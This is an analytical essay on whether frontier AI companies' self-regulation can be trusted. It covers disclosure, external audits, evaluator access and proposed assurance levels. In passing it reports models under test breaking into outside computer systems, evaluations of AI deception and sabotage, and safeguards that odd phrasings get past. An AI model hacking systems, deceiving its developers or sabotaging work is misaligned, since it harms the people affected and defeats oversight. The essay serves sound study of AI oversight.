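# Transparency and external auditing as conditions for credible self-regulation by AI companies

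## What self-regulation, transparency and external auditing mean for AI companies

AI companies self-regulate when they write, apply and enforce rules for their own conduct without a law that compels them to. Self-regulation matters most for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Their rules cover which dangerous abilities they test a model for, what test result would make them hold it back, and how they guard it against theft or misuse. Transparency and external auditing are two ways for outsiders to find out whether a company follows its own rules.

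Outsiders need a way to check because only the company knows whether it kept a promise to test a model or withhold a dangerous one. A careless company can publish the same statement about safety as a careful one. The result, as *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) described it in September 2026, is that most people agree the industry needs oversight, but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

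A promise is credible when outsiders have good reason to believe it, because a breach would probably come to light and would cost the company something. A little notation helps. Let *g* be what the company gains by breaking the promise, *p* the probability that outsiders discover the breach, and *c* what discovery would cost the company in customers, staff or fines. A company that cared only about profit would keep the promise when

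*p* × *c* > *g*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that skipping a test would let a company release a product three months earlier and earn an extra $1 billion, but that being exposed would cost it $4 billion. The company then has a financial incentive to keep its promise to test only if the chance of discovery is greater than one in four. Increasing either the penalty or the quality of inspection has no effect if the other factor, the chance of discovery or the cost of exposure, is zero.

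This crude model leaves out conscience. Many people at these companies seem to care about safety for its own sake. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new regulation, and added that the proposals would be good for his business. Both may well be true. But outsiders can influence *p* and *c* even though they cannot observe sincerity.

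### One claim about biological weapons

Suppose a company announces that it tested whether its new model could help someone make biological weapons and found the model safe to release. The whole procedure is self-regulation if the company chose to run the test, picked the questions, set the passing mark and decided what would happen if the model failed.

Transparency means publicly releasing information about models, data, tests, incidents and decisions. Here the company might publish how many questions it asked, how the model scored compared with trained biologists, and what score would have stopped the release. (A few laws now compel some disclosure of this kind.) Readers can then judge whether the test was sensible. A virologist might notice that every question covers textbook knowledge and none covers an experiment that has gone wrong, which is where a novice would most need help. But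 readers cannot judge whether the account is complete. The company may have run the test five times and published the mildest result, or tested an earlier version of the model than the one it sells. The company also cannot publish everything, because a list of dangerous questions with good answers would help somebody who wanted a weapon.

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or assesses risks. It might put its own questions to a model and report the score, which gives the public a measurement that the company did not make. This is valuable, but it measures the model rather than the company's conduct. An evaluator that finds the model poor at virology has not learned whether the company ran its own test, or what its managers did with the result.

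Someone has to look inside the company to learn that. An external audit is a check of a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, made by an independent party with access to non-public information. The auditor in the example would ask for the logs of every test run, compare the version the company tested with the one it released, read the messages in which managers approved the release, and check all of this against the company's written rule. Without a stated standard, the auditor could report only impressions. Audits also vary greatly in depth, and one proposal grades them into four AI Assurance Levels according to the confidence they can support.

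People use these words loosely. Much of what companies and newspapers call auditing is evaluation, and some of it is a conversation with invited experts. The distinction matters because the public learns mostly about the model from an evaluation, but can also learn about the company from an audit.

### Weights, data, outputs and three kinds of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on which parts of it the company opens. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the company's permission, so companies that do not release their weights guard them closely. The training data are the text, code, images and graded examples from which training derives the weights. The outputs are whatever the model returns,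 such as an answer, a computer program or a command to another machine. The internal activations are the many intermediate values the model computes between input and output.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An auditor checking the claim about biological weapons would ask the model questions about growing a pathogen and read the replies. If the model refuses, the auditor learns only that it refused that wording on that occasion. The model may still have the knowledge and reveal it in response to a cleverer question.

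Grey-box access also gives the auditor some of the model's internal values, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. The auditor might then see that when the model refused, a helpful answer was only slightly less probable.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and internal activations, and sometimes modify the model. The auditor could retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, then test how accurately it answers questions about pathogens. The results would better reflect what a thief could get from a stolen copy.

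All three terms describe access to the model, not to the company's records or staff, which matter more for some questions. For example, an auditor might quickly find out from the test logs whether managers overrode a failed test, without any access to the weights. Full white-box access alone may not reveal this.

### Voluntary promises from 2023 to 2026

The promises now in force go back to July 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more, including the chip maker Nvidia, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

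In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, in areas that included biological and cyber threats. Promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so they excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already on sale. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they complied.

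In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to state in advance what level of risk from a model it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where a company itself judges that disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

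A few companies already had safety frameworks before the Seoul promises made them a general expectation. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework just before the Seoul summit. These documents gave outsiders a written rule to hold a company to, which an audit needs. But a company can rewrite its own rule, and companies have kept their past commitments unevenly.

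The subject became urgent in the summer of 2026, after several companies disclosed that models under test had broken into outside computer systems. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Such evaluators are often called embedded because their staff work inside the company for a time, with access close to an employee's.

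Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both quickly welcomed the proposal. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Musk's own idea, which is that rival companies would test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them and to use the tests to study a competitor's product. They would therefore be strong evaluators, but it is doubtful whether they could be trusted as auditors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body since before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

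Critics asked why the industry should design its own supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, raised a related suspicion from the other political side, arguing that a slowdown that the leading companies arranged among themselves could preserve their lead.

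### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a short document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". All six companies had signed at least one of the earlier sets of promises. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven companies in 2023, did not sign the accord.

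The text consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes it at length under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

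| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
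| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a review of compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord carries no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to the summer's failures. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Sacks said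 the companies were "accepting responsibility".

In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised that outsiders would help test their models. In the accord, they make a new promise that an outsider will assess their controls, which is a step from evaluation towards audit. The wording makes it hard to tell how large a step this is. The outside party may be an "auditor or evaluator", as though the two were interchangeable. It will check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but even a weak control can operate as intended. The only recipients of its findings named in the four layers are the company's own directors.

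The timetable raises further doubts. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due, so at least at the start an auditor may have no settled standard to audit against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board review has only a target date. The companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In the inequality above, the accord may raise *p*, the chance that somebody discovers a breach, though that person may sit on the company's board, and it leaves *c* dependent on reputation.

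### The main evaluators

Few organisations have the skill to do this work. Five come up repeatedly:

- METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own, and investigates incidents at AI companies.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive their developers or secretly pursue goals of their own.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, builds open tools for examining what models do and what goes on inside them.
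- SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works on preventing pandemics and tests how far models could help someone make a biological weapon.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, in many cases before release and by agreement with the companies.

### Three positions

Almost nobody in this debate defends complete secrecy. The disagreement is over who decides what outsiders see.

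Some people think the companies should decide, because they know their systems best and wide access could spread trade secrets and dangerous knowledge. Sacks comes close to this view in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, where he argues that safety is the developers' own responsibility.

Others hold that independent auditors should have deep access to models, records and staff, because a company's published account of itself is too little evidence. Anthropic partly does this by inviting outside evaluators, though it still controls their access.

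Still others hold that audits need the force of law, because a company can narrow or withdraw any access it grants voluntarily. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, treats voluntary commitments as a beginning and calls for enforceable standards. The last two positions are compatible, and Amodei has argued for both. In June 2026, three months before he opened Anthropic to evaluators, he asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. He gave the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft as an example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

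## The companies' case for limiting outside access

The people who build a model usually know best which facts about it would be dangerous or commercially damaging to reveal, and disclosure cannot be undone. Companies therefore argue that they should decide who sees what. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Much of the argument over access depends on distinguishing these two reasons, since helping malicious actors could harm everyone, while revealing commercially sensitive information would mainly harm Anthropic.

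### The harms companies fear

Trade secrets are the main issue in the current negotiations. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that embedded staff will leave with them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026). Suppose a company has found a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. An embedded evaluator who learned the method could later take a job with a rival. A published chart of the company's training runs might also let a rival's engineers work out what had changed. Such a method could be worth a great deal when AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations on the stock market.

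This argument also has a public-spirited version, which is probably stronger. If every rival copies the method, the whole industry improves its models faster, and everyone has less time to make them safe. Anthropic used this argument to justify removing material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Deciding what to withhold is hard here because the pace of a company's progress is both a trade secret and one of the things the public most needs to know.

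Theft of the weights could do more damage still, because the thief would have the model itself. Each organisation that holds a copy gives thieves another place to try. If *n* organisations each hold a copy, and each has a chance *q* of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ,

assuming that the break-ins are independent. With a hypothetical *q* of 2 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent when only the company has the weights and about 11 per cent when five evaluators have them too. A small nonprofit may also be easier to rob than a company with a large security department. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR paid use of public models, and ran up a substantial bill, as METR (2026) disclosed in an update on its security. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained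 sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses.

Outside access can also threaten users' privacy, because a conversation with a chatbot can be as private as a medical file. An auditor who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice in practice would have to read some of those conversations or rely on the company's summary of them. Most users probably never expected an outsider to read what they wrote, and removing their names does little to protect them when they have described their illness, employer and street.

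A company's lawyers would also consider how an audit could be used in lawsuits. In American civil cases, plaintiffs can generally demand relevant documents from the company. If an auditor wrote that managers knew a model encouraged self-harm and released it anyway, a bereaved family's lawyers could use that finding against the company. Records of training data could be just as useful to authors suing over copyright. A company that commissions a thorough audit therefore creates evidence against itself that a competitor with less scrutiny does not have. This seems unfair to the more careful company, and it may make staff less candid with auditors.

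Some findings can be used as instructions, because anyone who reads that a particular odd phrasing gets past a model's safeguards can then use that phrasing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, warns in its report on third-party assessments that detailed documents about safeguards could help people defeat them.

Companies also object that audits would delay releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. Even the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. A company that released models on that schedule and waited for a rapid review each time would spend 38 to 51 per cent of the interval waiting, while a competitor that refused auditors could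 release its model first. This complaint has been harder to make since September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies backed a slower pace.

Companies also expect outsiders to misread what they find. An evaluator might test a model without its safeguards and find that it gives competent help with a pathogen, and a newspaper might then report that the public version does the same. The Frontier Model Forum points out that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's results, and that assessors' findings are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards. Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic removed from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it.

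### Who could carry out an audit

Even a company with nothing to keep secret would need competent auditors. In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that strong outside auditing would be a more ambitious way to hold the company to its safety policy, but said they knew of no third party able to do it. In the meantime, Anthropic had promised to ask outside experts for comments and to fund new evaluators.

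METR's staff agreed that METR was short of people and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company, but they thought the companies' willingness to share access and information was the tighter limit. They pointed out that some useful work needs few people, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe its procedures. If METR had a formal arrangement with a company but was too busy to run an evaluation, it would expect to say publicly that the fault was its own. A company would then lose little by offering access to an evaluator that turned out to have no time.

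Evaluators have since done much more. In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), reported on their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. In October 2026 six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's staff had suggested a similar arrangement two years earlier.

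This history supports METR's side of the 2024 exchange. When four companies opened their internal models, METR found the people to assess all four in one exercise. But expertise is still scarce. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, and that few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also stresses that access is of limited use without expertise and repeatable tests. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, which adds capacity, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no standards for their work exist yet.

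A lack of standards may be a bigger obstacle to full audits than a lack of auditors. Drawing on her work on METR's investigations, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. If she is right, full audits are rare partly because companies have written down few claims that an auditor could check, and training more auditors would not fix that.

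### What companies offer instead

The most familiar substitute for outside access is model documentation, often called a model card or system card, in which a company describes a new model and publishes its own test results. A risk report is more demanding because the company must also argue from its results to a conclusion about danger, and critics can then challenge that argument.

METR checked one of these reports unusually thoroughly, using a private version of the text and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review is encouraging for risk reports because Anthropic had made claims definite enough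 to dispute. It also suggests that such reports are a poor substitute for access, because METR reached its view with evidence that ordinary readers did not have.

Companies that invite outsiders to test a model often prefer to agree the scope beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum describes several uses for such tests. Assessors might repeat an experiment in which a model fell just short of a dangerous threshold, to check the result. They might also try to break the safeguards with their own methods, or design a test in a subject that the company's staff do not know well. In the Forum's account, the company decides when and how deeply to involve assessors, and gives them "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum wants companies to protect training data and weights, among other things. It also says that outside assessments should complement a company's internal work, not replace it.

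Such tests are a good way to catch mistakes, because an outsider who follows the company's written procedure may find that the company's staff ran the test wrongly. But a company that sets the scope can leave out whatever worries it most. The Forum acknowledges that reviewers who work from documents see how a company designed its safeguards but may not see how they perform under stress. The Forum also leaves broader auditing out of its report, so a company could follow all of its advice without letting anyone check whether managers had overruled a failed test.

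Internal audit is the most serious of the alternatives, because it does cover the company's conduct. Internal auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board and not to the managers whose work they check. The profession dates back to the 1930s, and internal audit is now standard at banks and listed companies. Gomez and colleagues work out what such a department could do at a frontier AI company:

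| What the auditors examine | Typical question | Cost and delay | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the company's tests reveal what the model can really do? | High | Fast |
| The systems around it | Would the company notice misuse or theft, and could it respond? | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Low | Slowly |

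Audits of governance are cheap because they rely mainly on interviews and documents. Their weakness is that a company can have excellent procedures and still fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the American credit bureau Equifax, which had a risk register and a policy for handling incidents, but left known flaws in its software unfixed until attackers exploited them in 2017.

Internal audit appeals to companies worried about secrets because the auditors work within the company's existing security, and no sensitive information has to leave. Gomez and colleagues describe its disadvantage as "marking one's own homework". They favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent chief auditor inside the company plans the work and sees the most sensitive material, while outside specialists join particular audits. One of their models for this is METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on whether its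 AI might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic restricted what METR could inspect, and METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. This protects secrets well, but the outside reviewer has to trust the company's account of the most important points.

Internal audit makes the board more likely to discover a broken promise. By itself it does little to raise *p*, the chance that outsiders will discover it, because outsiders learn only what the directors choose to tell them.

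### Refusing an auditor and refusing publication

The leading companies now dispute the terms of outside evaluation rather than claiming a general right to keep evaluators out. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access because it cannot publish everything, and OpenAI has promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October 2026 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knows decide for themselves what to publish, while it approves the reports of new ones. OpenAI said it wants to remove secret details but does not want to approve whole reports.

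A reason that justifies withholding something from the public may not justify withholding it from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. The table gives a rough judgement for each of the companies' reasons.

| Reason | Who would suffer the harm | As a reason to refuse an auditor | As a reason to refuse publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The company, and perhaps everyone if rivals speed up | Weak, if the auditor accepts limits on working for rivals | Strong for training methods, weak for conclusions about risk |
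| Theft of weights | Everyone | Strong against handing over a copy, weak against work on the company's computers | Strong |
| Users' private data | Users | Moderate, since an auditor can often work from samples | Strong |
| Lawsuits | The company | Very weak | Weak |
| Details useful to attackers | Everyone | Weak | Strong, at least until the company fixes the flaw |
| Delay | The company and its customers | Moderate for tests of the model, weak for audits of governance | Very weak |
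| Misreading | The company | Very weak | Weak, since the company can publish a reply |
| Too few auditors | Nobody directly | A reason for fewer audits, not for narrower ones | None |

Fear of lawsuits is the companies' most purely self-interested reason for limiting outside access. If a company has injured someone, refusing an audit protects the company at the victim's expense. Plaintiffs could also unfairly use a voluntary audit against a careful company, but lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by limiting how plaintiffs may use such audits, and the public would still get the audit.

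The worry about stolen weights is sincere and public-spirited, but it mostly concerns where the auditor works. If evaluators use the company's own machines, as METR's staff at Anthropic do, no extra copy of the weights is needed, and *n* in the formula stays at one. The evaluators could still leak what they learn, as any employee could. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 1,300 for Anthropic's workforce in 2025, so six more people would have increased it by less than half of one per cent. Far fewer employees will have had access to the most sensitive material, so the increase in risk is larger than that, but probably still modest.

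Security and delay are even weaker objections to governance audits, which do not require access to the model's weights and barely slow the engineers' work. The companies' best arguments therefore apply mainly to deep technical testing of the model, and hardly at all to audits of whether a company kept its promises.

Trade secrets are a harder case, because the secret and the safety finding are sometimes the same fact. But rivals can also learn from disclosure how to make AI safer. Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since legal and social barriers hinder private exchanges, and that these documents are usually too vague to help much. A company that kept quiet about a good way of monitoring its models would be protecting its lead at the expense of everyone's safety. To address the fear of misreading, Cotra proposes publishing more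 of the evidence, so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator drew a sensible conclusion from it. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out to protect intellectual property and because they are short of time.

### What companies disclose when the choice is theirs

Companies' record of disclosure is relevant to whether they should decide what outsiders see. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of university researchers began in 2023, is one of the few measures of that record that cover several years. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) drew up 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose, and gave 13 companies scores out of 100. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release.

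For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers asked 13 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did so, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, themselves. They then scored the reports and invited the companies to clarify their practices.

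The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so the 2025 result looks like a collapse. Part of the fall comes from the measurement. The researchers replaced many of the indicators and made several of them stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, and they added companies such as xAI and Midjourney that scored very low. The changes at individual companies are more informative:

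| Company | Change in score from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

All six companies were assessed on the same new indicators, so stricter scoring cannot easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2. Some companies plainly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

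Some of the secrecy fits the companies' stated reasons. They disclosed least about training data, computing power, model use and economic impact, and rivals would like to know at least the first two. Other gaps are harder to defend. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, even though a model that has already seen the questions can score well without the ability being tested. xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Companies could disclose something about risk without revealing trade secrets or details useful to attackers.

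The index is a limited test of the companies' position. It measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true, so a company could gain points for publishing its energy use while hiding a failed safety test. The scores also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and corresponded more with the researchers scored considerably higher. The 2025 scores came before METR's exercise with four companies and before Anthropic took in embedded evaluators, neither of which depended on a company publishing more itself. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose from disclosure than a company competing to build the most capable model.

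Even so, the dangers of disclosure alone do not easily explain the spread of scores. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals with similar secrets to protect, yet Anthropic disclosed nearly every item on the list that OpenAI did, plus others. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

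## The case for independent audits with deep access

If disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, one remedy would be to make companies disclose more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this would help but could never be enough, and that independent experts also need to see information that the public cannot. The paper's nearly fifty authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get some of the auditing work. These authors therefore have both relevant experience and an interest in the conclusion.

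### Why publication cannot justify trust

Advocates of independent audits with deep access concede the companies' best point, that many facts about safety should stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues expect confidential material to grow, partly because companies may keep some dangerous models for internal use, where the public cannot test them.

Even the facts that companies publish need expert interpretation, because a test score means little to someone who cannot tell whether the result would hold in ordinary use. Someone could read everything a company publishes and still have no good reason to trust or distrust the company.

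The company's own experts could do this reading, but they work for people who want to release the product. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or approve a model early. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

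The paper concludes that independent experts should examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors already do with company accounts. It proposes leaving most of the work to private auditors, because governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise, while public bodies set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

Outside auditors have also failed badly. The American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had auditors, yet collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Their argument therefore supports auditors who can displease a company without endangering their own business, which raises the question of who should choose and pay them.

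### Unchecked promises in the chemical industry

Boeing is only one case, and commercial aviation is exceptionally safe. A better test of self-checking would compare many companies that made a promise with similar companies that did not, and the American chemical industry provides such a test. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals. In its early years the programme had no outside inspection and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

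King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in their lines of business, and they reduced their emissions more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

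Later research mostly supports them on pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) matched members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. In a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion is obvious to everyone and expensive for the company, while neighbours may never notice a slow leak. In the notation used earlier, *p* and *c* were already high for accidents, so members had reasons to keep that part of the promise.

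In the mid-2000s the association made certification by outside auditors a condition of membership. The certificate covers a company's management system, not how much it emits, so a certified plant can still pollute heavily. The effect of certification is also hard to isolate, because members had to obtain it over the same few years and a company that disliked the rule could leave. There is therefore much stronger evidence that unchecked promises failed than that outside certification fixed the problem.

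Researchers could discover the failure only because American law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. AI companies publish no comparable figures, so a similar failure in their industry could go unnoticed for longer.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who has tested a model for three weeks cannot support the same conclusions as one who has worked inside the company for three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

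| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Access to models | When the authors thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Mainly black-box, with word probabilities and chains of thought | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Grey-box, with safeguards removed when needed | Early to mid-2026 |
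| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | White-box, for all models | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | White-box, with checks on the hardware | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

To see how the levels differ, suppose a company claims that it guards its best model's weights well and that nobody can copy them without approval from two senior managers.

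At AAL-1, the auditor would read the security policy and the organisation chart, interview a few key staff and collect signed statements from the company. The auditor could find that the policy did not exist, or that it let every engineer copy the weights, but not whether engineers follow it, because the auditor takes the company's description of its practice largely on trust. The auditor could conclude only that the company's account had no glaring faults. Testing the model, which takes up much of an AAL-1 audit, would barely help to check this claim. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage among the first audits at this level.

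At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They would interview staff in several departments, read records of past incidents and inspect a sample of the systems that hold the weights. They might find that engineers had switched off the two-manager rule during a hurried product launch and never restored it. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

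A simple calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose the weights sit on 50 systems, and the auditor picks ten at random. If five of the 50 have a faulty lock, the auditor has about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one has a faulty lock, the chance is 20 per cent. If managers can steer the auditor towards ten well-kept systems, the chance is zero. A thief needs only one faulty lock to reach the weights, and an AAL-2 audit can easily miss a single one, although it is good at finding widespread sloppiness.

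At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they stay for years. Several audit organisations share the work, and somebody other than the company pays them. They could monitor access to the weights in real time, and compare the company's use of computing power with its declared training runs to check for a secretly trained large model. They could then conclude that the company very probably guards every copy of the weights as it claims. They would still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. An insider who had tampered with the logs might be able to hide a copy.

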